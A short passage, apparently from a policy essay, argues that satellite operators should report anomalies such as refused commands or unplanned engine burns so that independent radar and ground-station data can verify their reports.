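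Operators should therefore also have to report events that don't need an explanation, such as a failed attestation, an unexplained silence, a refused command or an unplanned engine burn. Many will turn out to be harmless, but other people can check whether the operator reported them by comparing its reports with radar tracks and the logs of independent ground stations. The FCC's July order already requires licensees to share data on where their satellites are and where they are going, so part of this comparison could begin with the first satellite, at least for unplanned burns.
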